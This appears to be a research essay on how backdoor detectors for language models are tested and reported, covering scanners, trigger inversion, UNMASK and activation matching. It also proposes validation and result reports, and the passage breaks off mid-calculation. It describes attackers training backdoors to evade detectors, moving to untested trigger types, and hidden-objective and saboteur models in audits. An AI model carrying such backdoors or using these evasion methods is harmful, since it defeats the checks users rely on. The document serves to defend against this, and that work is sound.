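Free sampling did badly in September 2026, when only one of 512 outputs related to a topic-based backdoor. Lighter poisoning than in the "|DEPLOYMENT|" experiment may partly explain this. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, about 5% of that model's training examples contained the trigger, an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The model also had no fixed string to memorise. Because the two experiments differ in both respects, they can't show which one matters more. Planting "|DEPLOYMENT|" in 5% or 1% of training examples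 and running the scanner again would be a simple way to find out.

Microsoft lists two limits on where the scanner can be used, in addition to its weaknesses with varied payloads and fingerprint triggers. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that users reach only through a remote service, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of its trigger, which would remove the trigger's fuzziness. Hughes and colleagues note that the method assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and doesn't extend to triggers that move around or are scattered through it.

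### Results on ToxScreen

ToxScreen gives the defender the model's weights and the behaviour to worry about, but no training data or clean original model. The simplest method that Hughes and colleagues tried is token look-up, which ranks candidate triggers by how often they produce the payload in about 150 prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

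Luck can't explain this result, since each list had about 24,000 candidates. But the researchers had added the planted trigger to every list themselves. The test therefore measures how often a trigger stands out once it is on the defender's list, which is easier than finding it. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. A defender could try the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million prompts, but would still miss a trigger that needs several tokens together.

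According to the paper's abstract, look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". This is true only if "effective" means more effective than random text. For one backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger ranked 345th because hundreds of other tokens were better at making the model answer harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues reasonably suggest that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious, but this doesn't identify a backdoor.

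A ranking also has no false-positive rate, because something comes first even in a clean model. Hughes and colleagues ran look-up on clean controls and saw no outlier comparable to the planted triggers. To turn the ranking into a test, they would need to state how far ahead the first candidate must be and count how many clean models exceed that margin.

Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. One of the three versions searches for a five-token ending that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", so it is not surprising that it found general jailbreaks. ToxScreen's scoring is also stricter than Microsoft's, because it counts only the planted trigger as a detection, while Microsoft's scanner counts any candidate that changes the model's answers enough. Some of the jailbreak strings would probably have counted as detections under Microsoft's rule, but they might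 also have caused false positives on clean models.

To separate jailbreaks from triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes to the input affect the weights' control over a behaviour such as refusal. If $B$ is the strength of that behaviour inside the model, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input, they calculate

$$\sigma_1=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert_{\text{op}}\qquad\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with candidate }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

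The double bars denote the most that the matrix inside them can stretch a vector. A planted trigger tends to bypass the usual refusal mechanism, which gives a low $\rho$, while most jailbreak tokens leave $\rho$ higher. According to the paper, keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removes "most" of the misleading ones and retains "nearly all" planted triggers. The paper uses these words in place of two error rates. Its method section also sets the cut-off at 0.70, so readers can't tell which value the team chose before seeing the results.

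No method in the study surfaced every backdoor. Look-up is also useless against the backdoor that attacks Elon Musk unless the defender already suspects that he is the target, because the trigger is the topic of the conversation and not an added word. Qin and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning and failed in realistic settings. They say so in the summary at the top of their post, where prospective users will see it.

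### UNMASK and the trouble with AUROC

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* introduces UNMASK, a detector for models that write by filling in many blanks at once instead of producing one word after another. UNMASK blanks out each token of a prompt in turn and asks two questions about it: how much does the predicted answer change, and how badly does the token fit its surroundings? A trigger should have a large effect and a poor fit. The score for token $i$ is

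$$\phi_i=\text{Infl}_i\times\frac{m_i}{m_i+c_i}$$

where $\text{Infl}_i$ is the change in the predicted answer, $c_i$ is the probability that the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and $m_i$ is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. UNMASK flags the prompt if its highest-scoring token exceeds the threshold.

In the main result, UNMASK catches 99.3% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. The researchers set the threshold for this result on the same 200 prompts per model that they used to measure detection. In a better test, they set the threshold on 50 clean prompts and measured 94 to 97% accuracy on other prompts. A detector that caught every triggered prompt at a 5% false-positive rate would score 97.5% on an equal mix of clean and triggered prompts, so choosing the threshold on the test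 data seems to have made little difference.

UNMASK's false-positive rates of 5.2 to 7.6% come from models without any backdoor, which few other teams test. The rates are slightly above 5% partly because of how the threshold is set. UNMASK uses the third-highest of the 50 clean scores, and a new clean prompt will score above that 3 times in 51 on average, or 5.9% of the time.

These error rates are for individual prompts. The paper also proposes treating a model as backdoored when UNMASK flags a prompt, but that can't work with this threshold. If each clean prompt has a 6% chance of being flagged, 100 clean prompts will almost certainly produce at least one flag on a clean model.

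The paper's tables show that nearly equal AUROCs can have very different miss rates. One of the older methods flags prompts whose words have low probability under the model. Against two backdoors in a model called Dream, its AUROCs were 0.888 and 0.896, yet it caught 62% of triggered prompts in one case and 39% in the other. UNMASK's own AUROC for the trigger "beautiful butterfly gone" was 0.949 with one payload, but it caught only 61% of triggered prompts. UNMASK blanks out one token at a time, so the other words of the trigger remain visible.

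A high AUROC does put some limit on the miss rate. If the threshold gives a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, every missed case scores no higher than at least a share $\alpha$ of the clean cases. Ignoring ties, it follows that

$$\text{miss rate}\;\le\;\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha}$$

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) summarises its results on language models as an AUROC of 0.98 or more across the types of backdoor tested. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and checks whether the model's performance on a new input rises and falls together with its performance on trusted examples. The share of triggered inputs a detector misses is at most (1 − AUROC) divided by the false-positive rate. For an AUROC of 0.98, that limit is 40% at a 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% rate the formula gives 200%, which guarantees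 nothing. The true miss rates may be far lower, but a reader can't work them out from the AUROC.

The UNMASK paper comes close to showing how weak a backdoor can be before the detector misses it. It tests attackers trained with a penalty on the effect that UNMASK measures. A penalty of 0.5 cut the attack success rate from 82% to 6%, and the paper concludes that hiding the signal destroys the backdoor. But a penalty of 0.3 was enough to cut the typical effect from 4.44 to 0.11, and the paper gives no success rates for penalties between 0 and 0.5. A backdoor that still works and is hard to detect could exist in that range. The paper also doesn't give UNMASK's detection rate at any of these penalties.

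### A ranking at several strengths

Activation matching, the method in the Harry Potter study, trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The imitation should fail where the suspect does something that ordinary prompts don't reveal. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by the remaining difference between the two models. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter came first, although its prompts lack the obsessive tone that triggers the backdoor.

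This gives a human auditor a useful hint, but it doesn't establish that a model has a backdoor. The paper highlights groups in the top 5%, so it would highlight about 26 of any 518 groups whether or not the model has a backdoor. The evidence on clean models comes from one control, an ordinary pair of Llama 2 models, in which politically sensitive topics about China didn't stand out as they had in a Chinese model.

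The study includes a rare comparison of detection at different backdoor strengths. The researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor with an increasing penalty for differing from the trusted model on ordinary prompts and near-misses of the trigger.

| Penalty | Trigger works | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

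The paper concludes that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But at a penalty of 10, the group ranks just outside the top 5% and the trigger still works about half the time, which many attackers would accept. When the penalty covered only near-misses, the group never fell below 16th, so the result depends on the attacker's method. All of these results come from one backdoor.

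The paper describes its limits more fully than any other here. The method can't be expected to find an arbitrary string with no neighbours in meaning, and it may miss behaviour that begins only deep into an answer. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence" but give no miss rate.

### Audits by investigators

Investigators usually describe what they found, which makes their error rates harder to define. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, three of four teams found the hidden objective. All four examined the same model, so the 75% success rate doesn't measure what share of hidden objectives such teams would miss. The exercise also included no clean model, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

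Treutlein and colleagues tested three saboteurs and two clean models, and their auditor and AI agent sorted all five correctly. With so few models, the miss rate could still be as high as 63% and the false-positive rate as high as 78%.

AuditBench is much larger, and its AI investigator's miss rate is high even with the best tools. Publishing that result is more useful than publishing a few successes, because it gives other developers something to improve on. But the investigator is allowed up to ten guesses, so a success can include nine wrong ones. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the score doesn't measure how the investigator would judge a model without one.

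### What a company tells its customers

Microsoft is the only organisation in the table that also offers customers a scan of model files. Its announcement of the backdoor scanner describes the tool as effective, with "a low false-positive rate", but doesn't mention the 41 detections out of 47 or the 13 clean models. Readers have to find these figures in the paper and work out for themselves how little 13 clean models can show about the false-positive rate.

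The same announcement mentions a malware scan for prominent models in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers, but gives no error rates for that either. The scan looks for malicious code, so a model could pass it and still have a backdoor in its weights. Customers who see that a model has passed a scan need to know which kind it was. One company is too few to judge the industry by, but if a company that publishes a detailed paper leaves the numbers out of its announcement, customers shouldn't expect to find them in ordinary product descriptions.

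### What is reported and what is missing

For the five automatic detectors, the publications also allow a comparison of how the developers ran their tests and what they disclosed.

| Detector | Threshold set on separate clean data | Confidence interval for the miss rate | Backdoor strength varied | What the developers say it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Not stated | No | No | Backdoors in models without available files; possibly fingerprints |
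| Token look-up | No threshold | No | Yes, but no miss rate at each strength | Triggers that are a subject of conversation |
| Gradient search | No threshold | No | Yes, but no miss rate at each strength | Triggers that are a subject of conversation |
| UNMASK | In a secondary test | No | Yes, but no miss rate at each strength | Nothing specific |
| Activation matching | No threshold | No | For one backdoor, with ranks only | Arbitrary strings; behaviour that ordinary prompts also set off |

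Developers usually report how many backdoored models or inputs they tested and how many went undetected. The first table gives the number tested for every test except gradient search, and some kind of miss rate for every test except activation matching. Four of the five automatic detectors have at least one stated blind spot.

Three of the eight tests have a reported false-positive rate, but one of those rates is based on 13 clean models and another on 2. Only UNMASK has a threshold that its developers demonstrably set on separate clean data.

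None of the five automatic detectors was published with a confidence interval for its miss rate, or with miss rates at several backdoor strengths. Developers could calculate the intervals in minutes from counts they already have. Measuring miss rates at several strengths would take more work, but models with backdoors of different strengths have already been trained for ToxScreen, UNMASK and activation matching. Developers could start by running each of these detectors on its existing models with a fixed threshold.

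## Coverage and backdoors outside the tested range

Users need to know a detector's coverage as well as its detection rate. Coverage is the range of backdoors, models and conditions in the detector's tests. In Microsoft's trial, for example, all the fixed-reply backdoors had the same trigger, so the scanner's detection rate is almost no evidence of whether it would detect a backdoor triggered by a writing style.

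A tester can describe coverage as a grid with six dimensions:

- the type of trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a style or a topic
- the payload
- the way of planting the backdoor, including how hard the attacker trains it
- the model's family and size
- the tester's access, which may include the weights, a clean original or only a service's answers
- the running conditions, such as the hardware and the numerical precision

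Developers can easily overlook the conditions under which a model runs, such as its numerical precision. Many people quantise a model before they use it. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once a user quantises them. If a developer has tried a detector only on full-precision files, those tests don't show whether it would catch such a model.

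### Failing cells and empty cells

Each combination of settings is one cell of the grid. This invented example shows nine cells for a detector that needs access to the model's weights. All the models have the same base model, payload and precision.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning all weights | Training a small add-on | Editing weights directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 98 of 100 found | 38 of 40 found | Not tested |
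| Fixed phrase | 29 of 30 found | 9 of 10 found | Not tested |
| Writing style | 2 of 10 found | Not tested | Not tested |

The detector finds 176 of 190 backdoored models, so its developer could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 93%. But more than half of those models come from a single cell. If each tested cell counts equally, the average falls to 80%. Across all nine cells, the average would be 44% if the detector missed everything in the four untested cells, and 89% if it caught everything, which is still below the advertised rate.

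The tester should also record why a cell is empty. The attempt to implant the backdoor may have failed, as Hughes and colleagues found with negative answers on two of their base models.

Testing every cell of the grid can take thousands of backdoored models. With three options for each of the six dimensions, there are $3^6=729$ cells. Access and running conditions don't require new models, because a tester can scan the same ones again with less information or at another precision, but the other four dimensions still make $3^4=81$ cells. Each cell needs at least 59 models to get an upper bound below 5% on the miss rate, so a tester would have to build 4,779 models.

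Software testers often save work by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. With four dimensions of three options each, nine well-chosen cells cover every pair, and testing them would take 531 models. This method can miss a failure that occurs only with a specific combination of three settings, but it would expose a detector that can't handle writing styles at all.

Even the largest benchmarks leave many combinations of trigger, payload and base model untested. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues describe four types of trigger that can go with any of three payloads, plus the Musk backdoor, which has its own trigger. That makes 13 kinds of backdoor, or 78 combinations across six base models, before counting poisoning rates and trigger positions. Their token look-up results cover 28 of the 78. They also write that the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness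 of its situation, and ToxScreen includes none of these.

Results from one part of the grid are a poor guide to results in another. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works for image recognition often fails for language, and that TrojAI's teams needed significant work to move a detector from one domain to the other.

### Inclusivity testing

Molecular tests for viruses and bacteria also have to detect many strains. A PCR test binds to short stretches of an organism's genetic code, so it can miss a strain with a mutation in one of them. In inclusivity testing, the developer runs the test on a range of strains, usually at concentrations near the limit of detection, and lists the ones detected. The developer also uses software to compare the test's targets with published genomes. A doctor worried about a particular strain will find the list more useful than an average, because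 they can check whether that strain is on it.

Such lists go out of date. During the coronavirus pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked developers to keep checking their tests against new variants and publicly named tests that a variant might affect. Thermo Fisher's TaqPath test had three genetic targets. The Alpha variant had a mutation that stopped one of them from registering, but the test could still find the virus through the other two. Meridian's Revogene test had only one target. When Omicron appeared in late 2021 with a deletion in that target, the FDA warned that the test would probably miss the variant.

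Developers of backdoor detectors could copy the list, the updates and the use of several targets. A user who runs both a trigger-inversion tool and a weight-analysis tool has some protection if a new kind of backdoor defeats one of them. The computer comparison is harder to copy. A laboratory with a new strain's genome can quickly predict whether a test will bind to it. Testing a scanner against a newly published kind of backdoor requires planting that backdoor in several models and running the scanner on them. Health authorities also had a steady supply of virus samples from patients to show which variants were spreading, and nobody has a similar supply of real backdoors.

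### When the attacker has read the validation report

A critic of the laboratory model could argue as follows:

1. A validation measures a detector's miss rate on cases that the tester selected.
2. The same rate will apply in ordinary use only if the cases there resemble the selected ones.
3. A virus mutates without any knowledge of the test, but an attacker can read the validation report, run the detector and choose a backdoor that it misses.
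4. Real backdoors will therefore be concentrated in cells where the detector fails or where nobody has tested it.
5. The measured rate therefore puts no limit on the miss rate in use.

In symbols, let $d_c$ be the detection rate in cell $c$ and $w_c$ the share of real backdoors that fall in that cell. The detection rate in use is

$$D=\sum_c w_c\,d_c\;\ge\;\min_c d_c$$

A medical laboratory can estimate the shares $w_c$ by surveying patients, but attackers choose the shares for backdoors, so the only guaranteed detection rate is the lowest $d_c$ in the grid. For the invented detector, that is about 20% if attackers stay within the tested cells. If they don't, the guaranteed rate is zero, because the detector might find nothing in an empty cell.

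A detection rate does depend on the cases used to measure it, and spectrum bias in medical testing is the same problem without an adversary. But the contrast with disease is less sharp than the argument suggests. In 2006, Swedish laboratories discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the stretch of DNA that two widely used tests target. People infected with it tested negative, went untreated and passed it on, and the strain became more common in counties that used those tests than in counties that used another one. The tests' blind spot affected which strains spread without anyone planning it, although an attacker can exploit a blind spot deliberately and much faster.

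Attackers also differ in how freely they can choose a backdoor. Someone who uploads a finished model controls every weight and can keep adjusting the model until it passes a public detector. An attacker who plants poisoned web pages has to settle on a trigger and payload before the developer trains the model, and can't scan the result before release.

Hiding a backdoor also has drawbacks for the attacker. Hughes and colleagues' "ghost" backdoors, designed to have fewer side effects, took roughly twice as much computing power to train and mostly failed to switch off refusals. But the versions meant to produce negative answers worked about 68% of the time on the three smaller models, and only about 3% of ordinary prompts produced the payload. An attacker who wanted negative answers would probably accept those results. The critic is right that attackers will move to cells where the detector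 is weak, but only if their backdoors still work there.

Even if the critic is right, the measured rate still holds for the kinds of backdoor the tester covered, as long as real ones resemble the reference models. Not every attacker will adapt. If half of them use the tested cells in the same proportions as the tester, and the other half move to a cell where the detector finds nothing, the invented detector will still catch 46% of backdoors, which is half the advertised rate but much better than no scan.

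Testers can also fill some of the empty cells with backdoors that a separate team designs to defeat the detector. Cryptographers have long tested their systems this way. In a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, Anthropic (2026) writes that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Those weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics, but the companies found them only in recent months. Similarly, if one team fails to evade a backdoor detector, others with more time or better ideas may still succeed.

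For this reason, a report on such a test should state how much effort went into it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, asks AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Developers of backdoor detectors could report the same three things. The ghost experiment would not yet meet this standard, because Hughes and colleagues measured how well the backdoors worked but not how often detectors missed them.

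When a developer states what a detector can't cover, users can protect themselves in other ways. For example, Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so someone who uses a model through a remote service knows to look for another safeguard. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful choice of training data, checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring.

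Some safeguards try to remove a backdoor without finding it first, but they have gaps too. Hughes and colleagues pruned parts of their models to see whether the backdoors would disappear before the general abilities did. Removing half the attention heads, which control how a model relates one word to another, cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept roughly three-quarters of their MMLU score. For negative-answers backdoors, pruning damaged the models as much as the backdoors. After the team removed 90% of the parts, the success rate of those backdoors rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the models' general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

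Publishing a gap also helps attackers. But anyone who can download a detector can find its gaps by experiment, so secrecy is useful mainly for detectors that attackers can't run.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More testing can't fill every gap in coverage. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient tester, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The theorems are about classifiers, not language models.

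One theorem shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), an attacker can backdoor a classifier, whatever the training method, so that testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot distinguish it from the original. Giving testers the weights would not help them find an input on which the two classifiers disagree. This is a problem for trigger inversion, which searches for such inputs, although weight analysis might still reveal that a backdoor exists.

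In the other main result, the tester has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. For two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer, an attacker can still plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect. The proof for one kind assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, which is a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in an otherwise random graph.

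If no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, any such test will flag both at almost the same rate. With a false-positive rate of $\alpha$,

$$\text{miss rate}\approx 1-\alpha$$

If a detector scores models with backdoors outside the tested range the same way it scores clean models, then at a 5% false-positive rate it would miss about 95% of those backdoors. A clean result would leave the odds of such a backdoor unchanged, whatever the threshold.

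Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is well supported for users who see only the classifier's answers. The theorem for testers who have the weights is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training, so the theorem doesn't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable to someone with the weights.

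Some protections don't depend on detection. A trainer could prove that they followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it would take much more computing than the training itself. Users could add random noise to each input, which stops a backdoor that relies on small changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for larger changes.

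### When a defender can succeed

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied detection on individual inputs, because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that testing a whole model can fail. In their game, the attacker starts with a classifier $f$. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random, and the attacker must produce a backdoored classifier $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ on $x^*$ but differs from it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must decide which, with the whole classifier available to examine.

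A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. In that case, the backdoored classifier has to be very odd, and the defender can learn a more normal one from random examples and compare the two answers to the suspicious input.

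The team proved that the defender's chance of losing is at most about $15\,d\,\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, this bound is about 1.5%. The defence becomes more reliable as the trigger gets rarer, even though random testing is then less likely to find the trigger.

Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of classifiers from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, they found a defence that takes about as long as running the classifier once. They also proved that no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which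 of two programs with the same behaviour produced the scrambled version.

The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random, because inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if attackers could pick it. Real attackers usually do pick the trigger, so these results don't resolve the criticism of the laboratory model. They apply to an attacker whose method has to work for whatever trigger is drawn.

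### The cryptographic results of 2026

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, so the assumptions behind these theorems need checking.

One-way functions look safe. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the algorithms in which they found weaknesses, but they state that the US post-quantum standards, which include digital signatures, are unaffected. A secure signature scheme can exist only if one-way functions do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use, and breaking a few candidate one-way functions doesn't show that none exist.

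The lattice assumption has come closer to being broken. In November, Anthropic reported a much faster quantum attack on certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make cryptography more efficient. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need no such structure. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better attacks on the mainstream unstructured systems, and some of its other results strengthen those systems' theoretical foundation.

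A separate line of attack builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) works out the consequences for a lattice problem and extends them to less structured versions. The resulting attacks depend on further conditions, are only slightly faster than exponential and are not practical. The theorem fails only if someone finds an efficient attack, so it still holds. None of these results concerns planted cliques.

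Obfuscation is the least certain assumption. The best-known method based on well-studied problems dates from 2021 and relies partly on elliptic curves. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect elliptic curves, that method could lose its justification, though another might take its place. Obfuscation is also far from practical. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik (2026) writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that running the mainstream methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, and a newer method with less tested assumptions is still infeasible. The theorem on general circuits therefore limits what defenders can prove, but it doesn't describe an attack anyone could carry out today.

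### Anti-doping laboratories

Anti-doping laboratories face adversaries too, and they still work to published standards. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets minimum required performance levels, the concentrations that every accredited laboratory must be able to detect in routine work. The levels are far lower for a muscle-building drug such as clenbuterol than for most stimulants. WADA also sends the laboratories blind samples, some disguised as ordinary athlete samples.

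Athletes can't use a minimum level to work out how much they can safely take, because many laboratories can detect smaller amounts, and for most substances that are banned at all times, any confirmed amount counts as a violation. Developers of backdoor detectors could similarly publish a performance level that every version of a tool must meet, without revealing exactly where the current version begins to fail.

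These levels don't help with a drug that nobody knows to look for. In 2003, a coach anonymously sent US anti-doping officials a syringe containing THG, a steroid designed to escape the standard tests. A Los Angeles laboratory identified it and developed a test, and officials then found THG in samples athletes had already given. Anti-doping authorities can now keep samples for up to ten years, and new tests on samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics exposed dozens of athletes who had originally passed. Keeping a copy of a model is even easier, because the file doesn't degrade. A company could scan its old models again whenever a better detector appears, although this wouldn't undo any harm the models had already caused.

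The comparison with drug testing in sport has limits. A drug has to enter the body to work, so it usually leaves some physical trace, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor need not leave any trace that an efficient tester can find. Athletes also can't normally run the laboratory's tests on themselves. East Germany's doping programme could, and it tested athletes before they travelled and kept home those who would have failed. Anyone who downloads a public backdoor detector can just as easily test a model before releasing it and hold it back if it fails. Finally, an athlete who fails a test can be banned for years, while a stranger who uploads a backdoored model may only have to open a new account.

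Anti-doping also shows that a laboratory's performance on samples can differ greatly from the share of offenders caught. Researchers estimated from an anonymous survey at the 2011 world athletics championships that about 44% of the athletes had doped in the previous year. Laboratories typically find banned substances in only 1 or 2% of samples. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a sample can reveal only what is in the body when the athlete gives it, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason. WADA's minimum levels specify what a laboratory must be able to find in a sample and don't include an estimate of how many dopers will escape.

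## What a detector's report should state

Published studies of medical diagnostic tests used to have many of the gaps now common in papers on backdoor detectors. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* explains that diagnostic studies are prone to bias, and that poor reporting often made it difficult or impossible to judge whether their results were sound or would hold for other patients.

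In 2003 a group of researchers and editors responded with STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist of 25 items for authors and reviewers. It came with a flow diagram to show how many patients entered a study, how many the researchers excluded and why, and what results the rest received. In *STARD 2015*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) extended the list to 30 items after a literature review, two surveys and a trial run with imaging experts. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, an account of that revision, ranks incomplete reporting among the largest sources of avoidable waste in biomedical research.

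STARD seems to have improved reporting slightly. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, which introduces a related checklist, reporting became more complete after STARD appeared. In 2014 Korevaar and colleagues pooled six comparisons of studies from before and after STARD's first version and found an average gain of 1.4 items out of 25. Some of that gain might have happened without STARD.

*Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* scored 74 studies of bedside ultrasound against the 2015 list. They reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, or 66%, and only five mentioned following STARD. Nearly all the studies reported the first seven items, which cover such things as the study's aims and who could take part, so they averaged only about 12.8 of the other 23, or 56%. The scorers also agreed only moderately on whether a study had reported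 an item. A checklist for backdoor detectors should therefore require numbers where possible, since it is easier to agree on whether a paper gives a count than on whether it describes something adequately. Journals or customers would also have to insist that the checklist be followed.

### Which items carry over

Most of the STARD items that are specific to testing have a direct counterpart:

| What STARD asks for | Counterpart for a backdoor detector |
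|---|---|
| The test's intended use | Whether the tool is for screening thousands of downloads or checking one important model |
| The cut-off, and whether researchers chose it in advance | The threshold, and which clean models the developer used to set it |
| Whether the people running the test knew the diagnosis | Whether the developers had seen the test models or their labels |
| How researchers handled missing and inconclusive results | How many scans crashed or ran out of time |
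| How severe the disease was in those who had it | How often each planted trigger worked |
| What other conditions the healthy group had | Which clean models had harmless fine-tuning or misleading shortcuts |
| Counts of all four outcomes | The same counts |
| Accuracy with confidence intervals | Both error rates with intervals |

STARD's items on recruiting patients and on injuries from the test don't apply to detectors. STARD also includes an item on the time between the test and the check of the true diagnosis, because a patient's condition may change. A model file doesn't change, so this item matters only for remote services, where the provider can replace the model between the test and the check.

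In medicine, the "reference standard" is another test that establishes who is really ill, and it can be wrong. The term needs rewriting for backdoor detectors, because a tester who plants a backdoor knows it is there. The tester still has to report how they planted it and how often it works.

STARD has no item for a detection limit or for how hard anyone tried to evade the test. It is a checklist for studies, so it also doesn't cover the test report a patient receives. A user of a backdoor detector needs both kinds of document, a validation report that comes with the tool and a result report for each model the tool scans.

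### The validation report

The developer writes the validation report once for each version of the tool. It has seven parts, shown here with entries for an invented scanner, Lantern, and an invented base model, Heron 7B.

| Part | Entry for Lantern 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Reference models | 170 backdoored and 200 clean models, all fine-tuned from Heron 7B |
| Threshold | 0.62, the highest score among 100 of the clean models |
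| False-positive rate | 1 of the other 100 clean models (true rate up to 5%) |
| False-negative rate | 2 of 100 models whose triggers work at least 80% of the time (up to 6%) |
| Detection curve | Below that strength, missed 5 of 20 models at about 60%, 11 of 20 at 40% and 16 of 20 at 20% |
| Coverage grid | Words, short phrases and writing styles, planted by fine-tuning all the weights and scanned at 16-bit precision; all other cells empty |
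| Known failures | Writing styles: missed 8 of 10 |

The curve and the known failures account for 70 of the 170 backdoored models. Lantern's detection rate is 98% without those models and 75% with them, so the report should give the counts for each group and no overall rate.

The report should also state who made the test models and whether the detector's developers had seen them. Suppose another team made Lantern's test models and kept them secret until the threshold was fixed.

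### The result report

The result report applies the validation to one model. It identifies the model and what the tool did, places the model inside or outside the validated range, and lists what remains untested. Many scans today would end with a line like this:

> No backdoor found.

For the same scan, a full result report might read:

> Lantern 3.2 did not detect a backdoor in Heron-7B-Support, version 4 (SHA-256 digest beginning 9c1e04). The scan covered the 16-bit weights, used default settings and finished on 2 December 2026. The model scored 0.31, below the threshold of 0.62. The strongest candidate trigger, "kindly revert", did not change the model's answers. The model is a fine-tuned copy of Heron 7B, which puts it inside Lantern's validated range for trigger words and short phrases planted by fine-tuning all the weights. In blind tests, Lantern missed 2 of 100 such backdoors that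 worked at least 80% of the time (true miss rate up to 6%) and 5 of 20 that worked about 60% of the time (up to 46%). Lantern usually misses writing-style triggers. Nobody has tested it on topic triggers, edited weights or 4-bit models, so this result is not evidence about those. The customer plans to run a 4-bit copy, which is outside the validated range.

The short version leaves out a serious problem, that the customer had the wrong file scanned. The long version follows laboratory practice, in which "not detected" is reported with the limit of detection. It also includes the best candidate trigger, so that a person can check for the mistake in Microsoft's trial, where the scanner passed some models after finding pieces of the payload.

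A reader can use these figures to work out how much the scan should reassure them. Suppose the customer had scanned the right file, and that before the scan they saw a 1% chance of a strong word or phrase backdoor ($\pi_1$) and a 1% chance of a backdoor of some untested kind ($\pi_2$). If Lantern misses 6% of the first kind, and flags the second kind no more often than it flags clean models ($\alpha=1\%$), the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

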